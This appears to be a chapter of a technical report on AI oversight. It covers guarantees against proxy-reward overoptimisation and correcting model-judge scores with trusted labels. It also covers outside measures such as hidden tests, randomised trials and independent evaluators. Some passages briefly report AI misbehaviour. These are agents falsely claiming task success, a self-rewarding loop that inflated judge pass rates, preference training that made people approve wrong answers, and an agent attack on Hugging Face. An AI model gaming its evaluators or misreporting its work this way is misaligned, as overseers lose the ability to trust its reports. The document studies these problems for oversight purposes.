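Suppose proxy rewards are standard normal, so the top 1% average 2.67 and the top 10% average 1.75. If the average hidden cost, k, is 0.01, choosing from the top 1% guarantees at least 2.67 − 1 = 1.67. If k is 0.05, the same choice guarantees 2.67 − 5 = −2.33, while choosing from the top 10% guarantees 1.75 − 0.5 = 1.25. Developers therefore need to estimate k to choose the top fraction, q, sensibly. Taylor proved that no other strategy offers a better guarantee when developers know only the average hidden cost.

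The guarantee disappears if the proxy can also miss benefits of unlimited size. Large hidden benefits could then offset large hidden harms in the base distribution, so the average would be small even if the top fraction contained only the harms. Carey proves that in this case only imitating the base distribution has a guarantee. The guarantee also requires a quantilizer to choose between whole plans. If it picks from the top half separately at each of ten steps, a harmful sequence can become 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely as under the base distribution.

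Carey trained quantilizers on recorded human play in three simulated tasks. In all three, they achieved higher true reward than systems that maximised the proxy. In a task where a one-legged robot had to hop, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did much better than a system that simply imitated the recordings. In a driving task and a pinball game, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, even though pinball was the only task in which the guarantee applied. One likely difficulty is the small amount of data, because the top 1% of the 380 recorded pinball games is only about four games.

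### Pessimistic estimates

Pessimistic estimation addresses errors that come from having too little data. Developers score each policy by the lowest value that is plausible given the comparisons, instead of the usual best-fitting value, and choose the policy with the highest score. Suppose policy A has an estimated value of 2.0, give or take 0.2, and policy B 2.5, give or take 2. Developers would usually choose B, but with pessimistic estimation they choose A, because its lowest plausible value is 1.8 and B's is 0.5.

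This works because two of the three parts of true regret cannot be positive if the lower limits are valid. Valid limits never overrate the chosen policy, and the learned gap is at most zero because that policy has the highest limit. Regret is therefore at most the amount by which the lower limit underrates the truly best policy. That amount is small if the data covers the best policy's outputs well, even if it contains little information about bad ones.

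In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) construct a case in which the usual method fails however much data it has. All but one of the comparisons involve the same two actions, and the remaining comparison is the only evidence about a third. That single comparison can make the best-fitting model rank the best available action below another. Repeating the other comparison does not make this error less likely, so the expected regret stays above 0.1. The pessimistic method does not rely on conclusions drawn from a single comparison, so its regret shrinks towards zero with more data.

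Pessimism handles only the uncertainty that the statistical model represents. The proof assumes that people choose according to a Bradley-Terry model and that rewards are a weighted sum of known features. If most annotators prefer a plausible but wrong drug dose, more comparisons will narrow the interval around the wrong value. The lower limit is then invalid, so the chosen policy can still be overrated.

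### Comparing the assumptions

| Method | What it guarantees | What it assumes | Can developers check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated proxy with limited χ² | A floor on the gain in true reward | A known correlation on the starting policy's outputs, and an accurate χ² | Partly. Trusted labels give the correlation but can miss rare disasters, and large χ² values are hard to estimate |
| KL penalty with light-tailed errors | True value keeps rising as the penalty weakens | Errors independent of true value, no extreme errors, and no upper limit on true value | Tails only partly. Independence requires trusted labels on high-scoring outputs, and current evidence is against it |
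| Quantilizer | Expected cost at most 1/q times that of the base distribution | For a floor on true reward, a known average hidden cost and limited hidden benefits | Partly. Past records can show the average cost, unless most of it comes from very rare events |
| Pessimistic estimation | Regret limited by uncertainty about the best policy | A correct model of people's choices, rewards in an assumed form, and data that covers the best policy | Partly. Held-out comparisons test the model of choices, but nobody knows which policy is best |

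Limiting how far a policy can move from its starting point also restricts good changes. If the starting policy finds a correct proof once in a billion attempts, a policy that usually finds it has a χ² of about a billion. With a correlation of 0.8, guaranteeing any improvement in the true objective would then require a proxy gain of about 19,000 standard deviations. A quantilizer would need a q of about one in a billion, so its upper bound on expected cost would be about a billion times the starting policy's expected cost. Someone who can check the proof directly can confirm that it is correct without either guarantee.

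## Correcting model judgements with a few trusted labels

Limiting how far training moves a policy guards against future losses, but developers also need to know how well the current policy does, such as what share of its answers are correct. A model judge can grade 10,000 answers cheaply, but the pass rate it reports is wrong by an unknown amount. A trusted label, which is a verdict from the principal, an expert or a reliable check of the outcome, is far more accurate but far more expensive. If developers correctly combine many of the judge's verdicts with a few trusted labels, the resulting estimate has no systematic error relative to the labels, though any mistakes in the labels carry over.

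A judge that usually agrees with people still needs this correction. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that if a judge agrees with people on 85% of outputs, its pass rate can be up to 15 points too high or too low. These errors can reverse a ranking even when the judge favours neither model. Suppose a judge grades two models on yes-or-no questions by comparing their answers with its own, which are right 80% of the time. Model A is right on 85% of the questions and model B on 90%, and both are right wherever the judge is. Model A matches the judge on 95% of the questions and model B on 90%, so model B gets the lower score even though it is more accurate.

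### Subtracting the judge's average error

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference in 2023. The judge grades a large random sample of outputs, and both the judge and people grade a small random sample from the same source. The estimate is the judge's average on the large sample minus its average error on the labelled one:

true rate ≈ judge's rate (large sample) − [judge's rate (labelled sample) − people's rate (labelled sample)]

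Because developers choose the labelled outputs at random, the judge's average error on them is an unbiased estimate of its average error on the rest. A bad judge makes this estimate less precise but does not bias it.

Suppose a judge passes 85% of 10,000 outputs. On 200 further outputs, the judge passes 170 and people pass 140. The judge passes 34 outputs that people fail (false passes) and fails 4 that people pass (false failures). On this sample, it overestimates the pass rate by (34 − 4) / 200 = 15 percentage points, so the corrected rate for the 10,000 outputs is 85% − 15% = 70%.

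Almost all the uncertainty in the corrected estimate comes from the 200 labels. The judge's pass rate on 10,000 outputs has a standard error of only 0.36 points. The judge's error on a single output is +1, 0 or −1, with a standard deviation of 0.41, so its average error over the 200 labelled outputs has a standard error of 2.89 points. The combined standard error is 2.92 points, which gives a 95% interval of 64.3% to 75.7% around the estimate of 70%. The labels alone give the same estimate, with an interval of 63.6% to 76.4%. Matching the narrower interval without a judge would take about 247 labels, so the 10,000 judgements improve precision about as much as 47 extra labels would.

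Developers can get slightly more from the same data by giving the judge less weight:

true rate ≈ people's rate (labelled sample) + λ × [judge's rate (large sample) − judge's rate (labelled sample)]

With λ = 1, this is the original formula, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. In this form, the formula uses the judge only to detect whether the labelled sample was unusually easy or hard. In the example, the judge passed 85% of both samples, so no adjustment is needed. If it had passed 88% of the large sample, the original formula would have given 73%. The value of λ that minimises the estimate's variance is the covariance between the judge's and people's verdicts, divided by (1 + n/N) times the variance of the judge's verdicts, where n is the number of labelled outputs and N the number of others. In the example, this value is 0.65, which makes the data as informative as 272 labels instead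 of 247.

More judgements would hardly help. With the tuned weight, the first 1,000 judgements are worth 58 extra labels, and the next 9,000 are worth another 14. An unlimited number would add only about 2 more labels.

### Using sensitivity and specificity

An older correction comes from medicine, where Rogan and Gladen used it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for model judges. It needs the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of good outputs that it passes, and its specificity, the share of bad outputs that it fails. The judge's passes consist of good outputs it recognised and bad outputs it missed:

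judge's pass rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the judge passes 136 of the 140 good outputs and fails 26 of the 60 bad ones. Its sensitivity is 97.1% and its specificity is 43.3%, so the corrected rate is (0.85 + 0.433 − 1) / (0.971 + 0.433 − 1) = 70%. The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 0.40, and dividing by it multiplies any error in the numerator by about 2.5. The table compares the four calculations.

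| Method | Estimate | 95% interval | Equivalent number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 labels alone | 70% | 63.6% to 76.4% | 200 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 70% | 64.3% to 75.7% | 247 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned weight | 70% | 64.6% to 75.4% | 272 |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 70% | 59.4% to 80.6% | 72 |

The sensitivity and specificity method does worse here than using the labels alone. It uses the labels only to estimate how often the judge passes good outputs and fails bad ones, and discards the most direct evidence of the true rate, which is that people passed 70% of the labelled sample. Lee and colleagues calculate that, if sensitivity and specificity are equal and the judged sample is very large, the method beats the labels alone only when both are above about 85%. Even at 90%, it does so only when the true rate is between 17% and 83%.

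### When the two samples differ

Discarding the share of labelled outputs that people passed also has an advantage, because that share may differ among the outputs developers want to score. Labelled sets often predate the outputs under test or come from easier prompts. Prediction-powered inference assumes that the judge's average error is the same in both sets, while the older correction assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same but allows the true pass rate to differ.

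Suppose developers apply the 200 labels from the example to new outputs. In one case, the prompts are harder, so the true rate is 50%, but the judge's sensitivity and specificity have not changed. In another, the true rate is still 70%, but the outputs are more convincing and the judge's specificity has fallen from 43% to 10%.

| New outputs | True rate | Judge's pass rate | Prediction-powered | Tuned weight | Sensitivity and specificity |
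|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder prompts | 50% | 77% | 62% | 65% | 50% |
| More convincing errors | 70% | 95% | 80% | 77% | 95% |

Correcting with sensitivity and specificity gives the right answer for the harder prompts, while prediction-powered inference gives an answer at least 12 points too high. Tuning makes this worse because it relies more on the old labels. When the errors are more convincing, every method shows an improvement that has not happened, and the sensitivity and specificity method has the largest error.

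Lee and colleagues argue that sensitivity and specificity should be stable if developers keep the same judge and prompt. This is a strong assumption, because harder questions tend to have more plausible wrong answers, and judges respond to length and style as well as correctness. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that such factors can matter and discuss an extension that accounts for them. Developers who can label a random sample of the outputs they want to score don't need to assume that either rate is stable.

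### Why the saving is at most half

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on what any such correction can achieve. Suppose the judge agrees with people on at least half of a model's outputs, but on no more than the share the model gets right. Then no unbiased method can combine n random labels with the judge's verdicts to produce a more precise estimate than 2n labels would give alone, however many verdicts there are. On yes-or-no questions, the judge's agreement with people is its accuracy, so the limit applies whenever the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, as is usual when a developer tests a new model that is better than any available judge.

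The proof depends on how much the judge's verdict reduces uncertainty about whether an output is good. Before the verdict, an output from a model with a true rate of b is good with probability b, and the variance is b × (1 − b), which is 0.21 in the worked example. After the verdict, the probability is 80% if the judge passed the output (136 of 170) and 13% if it failed it (4 of 30), and the average variance falls to 0.153. This is 73% of the original, so even unlimited verdicts could cut the number of labels needed by at most 27%. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method that uses only the verdicts and randomly chosen labels can save more.

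At least half of the variance remains when the judge is no better than the model. The proof uses x, the probability that an output is good given the judge's verdict. A guess of "good" with probability x and "bad" otherwise is wrong with probability 2x(1 − x), which is twice the remaining variance, x(1 − x). Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge disagrees with people at least as often as the model fails, which is 1 − b of the time, this guess is also wrong at least 1 − b of the time. The average remaining variance is therefore at least (1 − b)/2. The original variance, b(1 − b), is less than 1 − b, so more than half of it remains.

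A judge can come close to the limit. Suppose that a model gets 950 of 1,000 outputs right, and the judge flags all 50 bad ones along with 50 good ones. The judge agrees with people 95% of the time, and half of its flags are right. With unlimited verdicts from this judge, 200 labels give as precise an estimate as 380 labels would alone. A judge that passes everything also agrees with people 95% of the time, but its verdicts save no labels. Developers therefore can't tell from the agreement rate alone how many labels a judge will save.

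The limit falls much further when the model and its judge make the same mistakes. Suppose the model is right on every yes-or-no question that the judge gets right. Then whenever the model is wrong, the judge gives the same wrong answer and marks the model correct. Dorner and colleagues prove that in this case, 200 trusted labels combined with the judge's verdicts are worth at most 225 trusted labels alone.

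### When a stronger judge saves more

If the judge makes only a fraction ε as many errors as the model, the limit rises from 2 to 2/ε. A judge with a tenth of the model's errors could in principle make 200 labels worth up to 4,000. A judge can be this much more accurate when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, when developers have enough data to train a specialised judge, or when a leading model grades a small, cheap one. Even so, a judge may not reach the limit. In the worked example, the judge disagrees with people on 19% of outputs and the model fails on 30%, so the limit is 3.2, but the judge's verdicts could achieve at most 1.37.

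Dorner and colleagues measured the best possible gain on several benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it exceeded 2 only when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 judged conversations, it never reached 2. Using the probability the judge gave to the model's answer, instead of a yes-or-no verdict, consistently increased the gain, but with Llama 3.1 405B as the judge it still stayed below 2 for models of similar or greater strength. They also split MMLU into its 57 subjects, since a judge could be much stronger in some of them, but when Claude judged GPT-4 the gain exceeded 2 in only six.

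Correcting model judgements with a few human labels can save money if developers buy no more judgements than they need. In *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, Divekar (2026) combined 30 human-labelled shopping searches with Claude 3 Sonnet's judgements of 60,000 others. The model's judgements cost $946 and reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50. Labelling about 18 more searches by hand would have had the same effect, so the model cost roughly $51 per equivalent label. Judging only 3,000 searches gave almost the same precision, which would bring that cost below $3.

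Divekar also used the method to rank three versions of a working search system, with 100 human labels and 8,400 model judgements. The judge's raw scores were too high for all three versions and could not separate them. The corrected scores ranked them in an order that a live test with customers later confirmed. One correct ranking of three systems is modest evidence, since a random guess would be right one time in six.

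### Which estimates are tightest

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compare the methods when the trusted labels are drawn at random from the outputs under test. They prove that, in large samples of pass-or-fail verdicts, prediction-powered inference with a tuned weight has the lowest variance any such method can reach. Estimating the true pass rate and the judge's two error rates together by maximum likelihood does equally well. Untuned prediction-powered inference has higher variance, and correcting with the judge's sensitivity and specificity has the highest, unless the judge is perfect. In simulations, tuning typically narrowed the confidence intervals by 35% to 55%.

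The methods ranked in the same order on real data. Chen and colleagues used votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers, to compare Claude Opus 4 with three other models. They kept a random 10% of the votes as labels, had GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 judge the rest, and calculated a 90% interval for Claude's win rate in each of 1,000 random splits. The tuned and maximum-likelihood intervals were 27 to 30 points wide and contained the true win rate about as often as they should. The untuned intervals were 35 to 44 points wide. The intervals based on sensitivity and specificity always contained the true rate, but only because they were 76 to 96 points wide, which made them nearly useless. In some cases, the intervals from the judge's raw scores missed the true rate in every split.

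Even the best of these results gives little reason to use the judges. Without a judge, the 41 to 49 human labels in each comparison would have given intervals about 24 to 26 points wide by the usual formula. Lee and colleagues found something similar when they tested seven judges on other Chatbot Arena comparisons. None was accurate enough for the sensitivity and specificity method to beat the human labels alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

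A single tuned weight may not be the best choice for ratings on a scale, because the true quality gap between ratings of 2 and 3 may be much larger than the gap between 1 and 2. Developers can instead use the labelled sample to estimate the average true quality for each rating separately. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, this gave narrower intervals than a single weight.

With very few labels, accepting a little bias can reduce the total error. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses maximum likelihood but keeps the judge's error rates within ranges that are plausible given the labelled sample. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, equivalent to having roughly 10% more labels. Grouping outputs by the judge's confidence and estimating each group separately raised the reduction to as much as about 30%.

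Wrong limits on the judge's error rates bias the estimate, and more data does not remove the bias. Shen and colleagues prove this for fixed error rates, and show that the false-alarm rate, the share of good outputs that the judge flags, matters most when failures are rare. If 2% of outputs are failures, a mistake in the assumed false-alarm rate shifts the estimate 49 times as much as an equal mistake in the assumed share of failures the judge catches.

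### Where the intervals fail

The most serious failures occur when developers use one model's labels to correct another's scores. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The judge, Mistral Large, read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The labels came from a random third of the questions. The table gives Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

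| Method | Biology (true lead 4.8) | Mathematics (true lead 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Sensitivity and specificity, Qwen's labels for both models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Sensitivity and specificity, each model's own labels (twice as many) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference, each model's own labels | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) |

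With borrowed labels, the correction moved the biology estimate further from the truth and still gave an interval that excluded zero. The judge had passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's, so correcting Gemma's score with Qwen's sensitivity made Gemma look much worse than it was. Fiedler derives the size of this bias:

bias = [true rate × (difference in sensitivity) − (1 − true rate) × (difference in specificity)] / J

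Each difference is the value for the model under test minus the value for the model that supplied the labels, and J is Youden's J for the model that supplied the labels. With a J of 0.4, a true rate of 70%, and sensitivity 10 points lower for the model under test, the estimate is 17.5 points too low.

Fiedler recommends reporting each model's J and the difference between the two values, and treating a clear difference as a reason not to share labels. A small difference does not show that sharing is safe. In mathematics, the interval for the difference in J included zero, but borrowed labels still produced a confident lead for Qwen when the two models were practically equal.

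In biology, the tuned method's estimate favoured the better model, but its interval did not contain the true lead. Fiedler attributes the poor results there to the weak judge, whose J for Gemma was only 0.09. The estimates also depend on one random division of the questions. When the judge is this weak, tuning gives most of the weight to the labelled third, and an unrepresentative third could have caused the miss. So the result is not good evidence that these intervals usually fail when each model has its own labels.

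### How to draw the labels

Prediction-powered inference needs a random sample of the outputs under test. If developers label only the outputs on which the judge seemed unsure, its average error on these will not match its average error overall. They can label some kinds of output more often than others if they choose the probabilities in advance and weight the results. For example, if they label every output that the judge flags and a random 1% of the rest, each labelled output from the rest must count 100 times. Chen and colleagues give the general formula, which divides each correction by that output's probability of being labelled.

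The sensitivity and specificity method allows more freedom in choosing which outputs to label, because it measures the judge's accuracy on good and bad outputs separately. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten of each in a pilot, then adding more of whichever kind contributes more uncertainty. This narrows the intervals, but the chosen outputs must be typical of their kind. A set of unusually obvious mistakes would make the judge's specificity look too high.

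The number of labels depends on the precision that developers need. For a true rate of about 70%, an interval of plus or minus 3 points takes about 900 labels without a judge and about 650 with unlimited verdicts from the judge in the worked example.

Developers cannot measure a judge's errors with the same labels they used to improve it. If they rewrote its prompt until it agreed with 200 labels, its error rate on those 200 will be lower than on other cases, and the correction will be too small.

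### Why optimisation requires new labels

A correction applies only to the policy whose outputs people labelled, because optimising the policy further can change the judge's error rates even if the judge stays the same.

In Zhou's self-rewarding loop, the judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed at about 20%. Labels collected before training would have shown that the judge overstated accuracy by 52 points on average. Prediction-powered inference would have subtracted those 52 points from the new pass rate and estimated the trained policy's accuracy at 42%, more than twice the true figure. With the same labels, the sensitivity and specificity method would have given more than 80%, because the judge's specificity had fallen from about 35% to below 10%. With labels on the trained policy's answers, both methods would have given about 20%, give or take sampling error.

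Developers cannot tell from the judge's pass rate whether they need new labels. A rise from 72% to 94% could come from better answers or from more convincing wrong ones, and the rate could stay constant while an increase in false passes offsets a fall in correct answers. Developers therefore need to label a new random sample whenever they rely on the score after more training, a change to the system's prompt, or stronger best-of-n selection.

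Developers also need new labels after choosing between checkpoints, even if each checkpoint had its own labels. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good and developers estimate each one's true rate with a standard error of 2.8 points, as with the tuned method in the worked example. The highest estimate will be about 4.3 points too high on average, for the same reason that the best of ten worthless actions looks valuable. A new sample of labels for the chosen checkpoint gives an unbiased estimate.

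Confirming a small improvement takes many labels when the labelling is repeated after training. With 200 labels before training and 200 new ones afterwards, the 95% interval for the change is about 7.7 points either way, so a real gain of 5 points would often be indistinguishable from none. Using the same prompts both times usually narrows the interval, because differences in difficulty between prompts then largely cancel.

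## Measures taken outside the learned system

Trusted labels can correct a judge, but most of them are a person's opinion of an output, formed soon after reading it. They don't show whether a refund arrived, anyone used the code or a patient recovered. To find that out, someone has to measure what happened outside the learned system.

### What makes a measure independent

A measure is independent of a learned score if it passes three tests:

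1. Nobody used it to train the system or to choose between versions of it.
2. Its errors are unrelated to the scorer's errors.
3. Its unit is one that the principal recognises, such as hours saved, defects, money or harm.

Many measures pass only some of these tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated how much work goes into OpenAI's public Codex repository by asking three leading AI models how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each merged change without AI. Any employer understands hours of skilled work. But the estimates come from language models and depend on the change as written, so an agent that writes 400 lines where 100 would do could raise the estimate without achieving more.

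An outside measure that shares some of the learned objective's errors still overstates success. Similarly, when a proxy reward model shares an error with the gold reward model used to judge it, more of the proxy's gain looks real than actually is.

### Five candidates

An end-state check is a program that compares the environment's stored data after a run with what the task required. Programs of this kind exposed agents' false claims of success. For a refund, the check would look for a payment record with the right amount and account, and confirm that no other order had changed.

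Hidden tests do the same for software. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bug reports, a model receives a description of a problem and the code as it stood before the fix. As Epoch AI explains, the benchmark then applies the model's patch and runs tests that failed before the fix and should now pass, along with tests that passed before and should still pass. OpenAI points out that the tests may reject a different solution that works just as well, because developers often wrote them to validate one specific change. Epoch AI estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks are flawed, which makes differences between models that score above 90% hard to interpret.

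Experts can judge whether they would accept the system's work, taking into account requirements that nobody turned into a test. A randomised trial uses chance to decide which people use the system, or which tasks it is used for. This makes the groups with and without the system alike on average, so a difference in results beyond random variation is due to the system. Incident records count the harm that people notice after release.

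| Measure | Unit | Cost | Delay | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-state check | Tasks with the right records in place | Writing a check for each task | Seconds | Effects outside the records, and needs that nobody specified |
| Hidden tests | Tasks that pass every test | Writing tests, or collecting existing ones | Minutes | Poor design, and damage that no test covers |
| Expert acceptance | Pieces of work an expert would use | Expert time for every item | Days | Errors that experts overlook |
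| Randomised trial | Hours, output or money gained | Participants' pay and months of research | Months | People and tasks that stay out of the trial |
| Incident records | Harm or money lost | Little to collect, more to investigate | Weeks to years | Harm that nobody notices or reports |

Incident records count the harm the principal cares about, but the counts are hard to turn into rates. Suppose a system does harm in 1,000 of a million conversations a month, and users report 5% of the cases, producing 50 reports. If the developer halves the harm and an easier form triples the reporting rate, reports rise to 75. Records that begin at release also miss earlier incidents. Apollo Research, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), notes that the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, arose long before there was a final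 version to test.

Software is the best-studied case, because researchers have applied several of these measures to the same kind of work.

### Tests passed and code accepted

In March 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared SWE-bench Verified's tests with the judgement of people who maintain the software. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

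About 56% of the models' attempts passed the tests, but the maintainers would have merged only about 21%. Because reviewers are inconsistent, METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years earlier, and they accepted 68% of them. Dividing the models' merge rates by 68% leaves an average gap of 24 percentage points between the test pass rate and the merge rate. After this adjustment, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests were still not good enough to merge.

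The maintainers rejected some patches for verbose code or for ignoring the project's conventions. Others had passed the tests but broke different parts of the program or did not fix the reported problem. METR found little sign that valid patches failed the tests. This happened on only one of the 27 problems for which maintainers also reviewed failed patches.

The adjustment is a weak point because it relies on only 47 human patches. The 95% interval around 68% runs from about 55% to 81%, which would put the gap anywhere from 18 to 30 points. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The maintainers also worked without their usual automated checks, and each model had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the patch after a first review. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. All five models are also old,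 and newer ones may do better.

### Estimated and measured speed

Even accepted code may not have saved anyone time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's randomised trial of whether AI saves developers time. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in mature projects that they had known for five years on average, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI.

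Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, so the developers had mistaken a slowdown for a speedup, even though they were experts judging their own work and had no reason to favor the tools.

The size of the slowdown is less certain, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%, and it applies to tools from early 2025. That August, METR began a second trial using newer tools, with ten of the original developers and 47 new recruits. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took the original developers 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the new recruits, the reduction was 4% (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

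METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would otherwise take 20.

Suppose AI halves the time for 30 of 100 equally long tasks and doesn't change the other 70, so the true saving is 15%. If developers keep 20 of those 30 out of the trial, only 10 of the remaining 80 tasks benefit, and the trial shows a saving of about 6%.

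For this reason, METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates, but it is harder to tell which way other problems bias them. Developers who ran several agents at once could not say how long each task had taken. Some chose different kinds of tasks when they had AI, so an hour saved on those tasks may not be worth an hour of their previous work. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers choosier.

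Surveys avoid the problem of refusal but rely on self-assessment again. In May, METR (2026) reported that the median respondent estimated working three times as fast with AI, while the trial's February figure for the original developers amounts to 1.2 times. The two groups differ, and the trial's figure is probably too low, so the comparison doesn't show how much the respondents exaggerated. But METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between perceived and actual speed, gave lower estimates of how much value AI added to their work than any other group in the survey.

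Trials can also randomise people instead of tasks. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined three company trials in which a random subset of 4,867 developers received an AI assistant that suggested code as they typed. Those who used it completed 26% more tasks, with a 95% interval from about 6% to 46%. This is compatible with METR's trial, because less experienced developers gained more and the companies counted tasks instead of timing them. The number of completed tasks measures activity more than benefit, since a developer can raise it by splitting the work into smaller tasks.

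### More code, somewhat more software

The effect of AI appears smaller on measures further from writing code. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not. Commits (saved sets of changes) rose by 40% with autocomplete, by 140% once developers also had interactive agents, and by 180% with autonomous agents. According to MIT Sloan's September 2026 account of the study, the full set of tools led to only 50% more projects and 30% more releases. Each release therefore took about 2.2 times as many commits as before.

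IT Brew reports that interactive agents raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests (proposed changes) by 65% and releases by 20%. A company could truthfully report any of these numbers as its gain from AI.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking effect to the human work that remains, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This means that one is a poor replacement for the other. In a standard production formula with equal weights for the two, and both starting at 1, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

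output = (½ × AI⁻³ + ½ × human⁻³)^(−1/3)

If the AI input rises to 2.8 and human effort stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even an unlimited AI input would raise it by only 26%. If human effort also rose by 20% in the first case, output would rise by 47%. The equal weights are only an illustration, but they show how nearly tripling the amount of code can produce a modest rise in finished software.

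The study wasn't randomised, so some of the rise in commits may reflect developers who adopted AI just as they started a busy project. That could exaggerate the effects, but it would not easily explain why they are smaller for releases than for commits. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose moderately, but total usage, which matters if the aim is software that people use, did not rise.

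Researchers still have to infer output from activity when they can observe only activity. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) inferred from several economic models that coding agents alone had more than doubled an Anthropic researcher's output. He assumes that code is as good and as concise as it used to be, but the maintainers' complaints about verbose patches give some reason to doubt this. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

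### When people approve of wrong answers

Expert acceptance is an imperfect measure because experts can be wrong. If they consistently accept convincing errors, more reviews will not help, and training a model to win their approval could make the problem worse.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues gave people between three and ten minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about a long text, or programs it had written. Preference training did not make the model more accurate, but it made people more likely to approve its wrong answers, by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs.

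Researchers who later re-examined the code attributed much of the effect to bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claim. It is therefore unclear how much ordinary preference training raises approval of wrong answers. The mechanism is plausible, since Zhou's self-rewarding loop had a similar effect, though its judges were models, not people.

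Human approval can be more accurate when the judges have help. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), two models argued for opposite answers to a question about a story that the human judge could not read. Judges picked the correct answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the debate. The debaters could quote the story, and a program confirmed that the quotes were real, so the judges had some evidence that did not depend on either model's honesty. Without such a check, help can make the judgment less independent of the system under test. If the assistant and that system were trained similarly, a flaw that both overlook will probably get past the person too.

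Delaying feedback helps in a different way, by letting people judge the result of an answer instead of the answer itself. A shopper who is told that a television has a certain feature may be pleased with the answer until the television arrives without it. *RLHS* (Liang et al., 2025) trained models on feedback that was given after a simulation of the answer's consequences. In a study with real users, these models helped people reach their goals more often than models trained on immediate feedback. However, a language model simulated the outcomes used in training, so the method inherits that model's mistakes about the world. Real outcomes would avoid this problem, but a patient who received a wrong dose may not find out for months, or may never connect the harm with the answer.

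### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Who does the measuring also matters, because a developer chooses what to test and what to publish. OpenAI describes outside assessment as protection against "self-confirmation". Until recently, outside evaluators worked under tight limits. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) had to get its report approved by OpenAI's communications and legal teams. Readers of such a report can't tell whether the evaluator found no problems or the company would not let it describe them.

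Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces that METR staff now have "employee-like access". It sets conditions for the evaluators' independence, such as holding no equity in Anthropic, and likens the arrangement to the examiners that regulators place in large banks. Anthropic can't veto a report, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR may comment publicly on whether the redactions were justified.

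On 5 November, METR published its first large assessment under close access, which examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

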